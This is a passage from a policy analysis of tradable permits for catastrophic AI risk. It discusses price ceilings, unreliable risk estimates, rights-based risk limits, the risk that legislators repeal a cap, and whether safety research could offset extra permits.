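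A much smaller error could reverse the case for a price. Under Weitzman's formula with flat marginal harm, a price stops being the better choice once the harm per permit rises by more than half as much as the cost of avoiding the risk. If that cost were typically $1 billion above or below the regulator's estimate, the harm would only have to move in the same direction by $500 million, or about 10% of the $4.8 billion price. That would happen if assessors underestimated the risk by roughly 10% when costs were high and overestimated it by as much when costs were low.

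Developers would also have a strong incentive to push for low risk estimates, as the AI Futures Project and Koessler and colleagues warn. At $4.8 billion a permit, persuading the assessors to lower an estimate by ten in a million would save a developer $48 billion. A low price ceiling would weaken this incentive, but it would also let developers pay little for the real risk they create.

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help decide which AI capabilities need stronger safeguards, but not as the only basis for the decision. That advice would not work for a market in risk permits, because each developer would need an exact risk estimate to know how many permits to buy. Christoph's permits would avoid this problem by covering computing power, which companies already meter and bill, but computing power would be a worse measure of risk.

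### A limit that expresses a right

Some people would reject a price ceiling even if the assessors were accurate and the price equalled the harm. They think a company has no right to risk other people's lives, however much it pays. Koessler and colleagues note that limits on risk can rest on human rights or fairness as well as on costs and benefits. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, although a death there adds no more to the expected death toll than a death elsewhere.

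A right to face no risk at all would rule out the cap too, because the cap lets companies impose 1,000 one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe every year. A more defensible version of the right allows small risks and forbids large ones. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death is "broadly acceptable" below one in a million and "unacceptable" above one in 10,000. An AI law could likewise issue a few permits at the start, sell more from a limited reserve at a high price, and allow none above a fixed limit. Someone who believes in this kind of right could accept the reserve but not unlimited sales, which would let a rich enough company buy enough permits to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

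### If the cap is unaffordable

A strict cap protects people only as long as it stays in force, a concern Pizer raised about carbon targets. An AI cap could come under more pressure than a carbon cap, because legislators might fear losing a technological lead as well as money. Developers could also move their work abroad or conceal it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if the law required AI developers to insure against catastrophes and no insurer would cover them, halting AI development for that reason would be "a pyrrhic victory". It supports compulsory insurance only for the few most advanced developers and only for specific catastrophic risks.

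An invented example shows how much this argument depends on whether legislators would repeal the cap. Suppose the ten-year risk would be 10% without any cap, and there is a 20% chance that legislators repeal a fixed cap soon after passing it. The expected risk under the fixed cap is then 2.8% (an 80% chance that the cap survives and the risk is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is repealed and the risk is 10%). Suppose also that legislators would never repeal a cap with a price ceiling, but that the ceiling leads to one bad year. The risk under that cap is 1.9%, so it is safer than the fixed cap. If the chance of repealing the fixed cap is below 10%, the fixed cap is safer.

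The comparison makes the ceiling look better than it should, because legislators could repeal the ceiling too, or could lower its price, as Washington State did for carbon. An outside-cap reserve might also relieve enough pressure to prevent repeal, with a total risk of 1.3%. But that is a guess, since neither RGGI's reserve nor California's stopped officials from changing supply in 2026.

The best argument for allowing some extra permits is that the cap might otherwise be repealed. This argument does not require putting a value on extinction, but it justifies only the smallest release, at the highest price, that would keep the law in place. It does not justify selling permits to a developer that merely finds the cap inconvenient.

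### Whether anyone could replace the extra risk

The AI equivalent of California's old ton-for-ton rule would be a duty to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each extra permit. If developers bought the 9,000 extra permits in the example, the duty would be to remove a 0.9% chance of catastrophe.

Replacement reductions could also come from other catastrophic risks, which lie outside the AI cap as forests lie outside a carbon cap, but some of these risks are far too small. On Weitzman's figures, the chance that a very large asteroid hits the Earth in the next two centuries is around one in a million, so preventing every such impact in that time would replace about one permit. Pandemics or nuclear war may offer larger reductions, but their probabilities are also hard to measure.

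The government could instead pay one AI developer to work more safely. That developer would then need fewer permits and could sell the spare ones to a competitor, leaving the total unchanged, as can happen with subsidised electric cars under California's cap. To lower the total, the government would have to cancel the spare permits. Only 1,000 permits would be issued each year, which is too few to replace 9,000 quickly.

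Safety research is more promising because it could make every later model less dangerous. But some of the research would have happened anyway, and nobody knows how much risk the rest would remove. As a middle case, Jones assumes that AI poses a 1% risk, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year of national output would remove half of that removable risk. Each one-in-a-million reduction would then cost about $11.6 billion on average (calculated), more than twice the harm-based ceiling price. The first reductions would be cheaper, and Jones chose these values only for illustration. Still, with a ceiling of $10 million, research would have to be more than a thousand times as effective as that average for the money to offset the extra risk.

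Timing is just as difficult. Even in Gan's scenario, where safety research works fairly well, halving the risk takes about eight months if the company devotes its usual 5% of computing power to safety (calculated). Research funded by a ceiling sale would achieve little before the three months when the models are most dangerous were over. Unlike a late cut in carbon emissions, a late reduction in AI risk would be useless if the catastrophe had already happened.

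The reductions would therefore have to come before the permits, as they do in the safest of the strategies Gan studies in detail. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path a year late. Its computing power has grown fourfold by then, so it can repeat the path with an eighth of that power instead of half and devote the rest to safety. The risk falls from 75% to 8% even if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes, but customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

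A regulator could follow the same order by spending ordinary auction revenue on safety research and selling extra permits only after assessors had verified an equal reduction in risk. If the assessors were right, the ten-year total would stay at 1.0%. But the regulator could sell only as many extra permits as the verified reduction covered, so the price could rise above the ceiling once they ran out.
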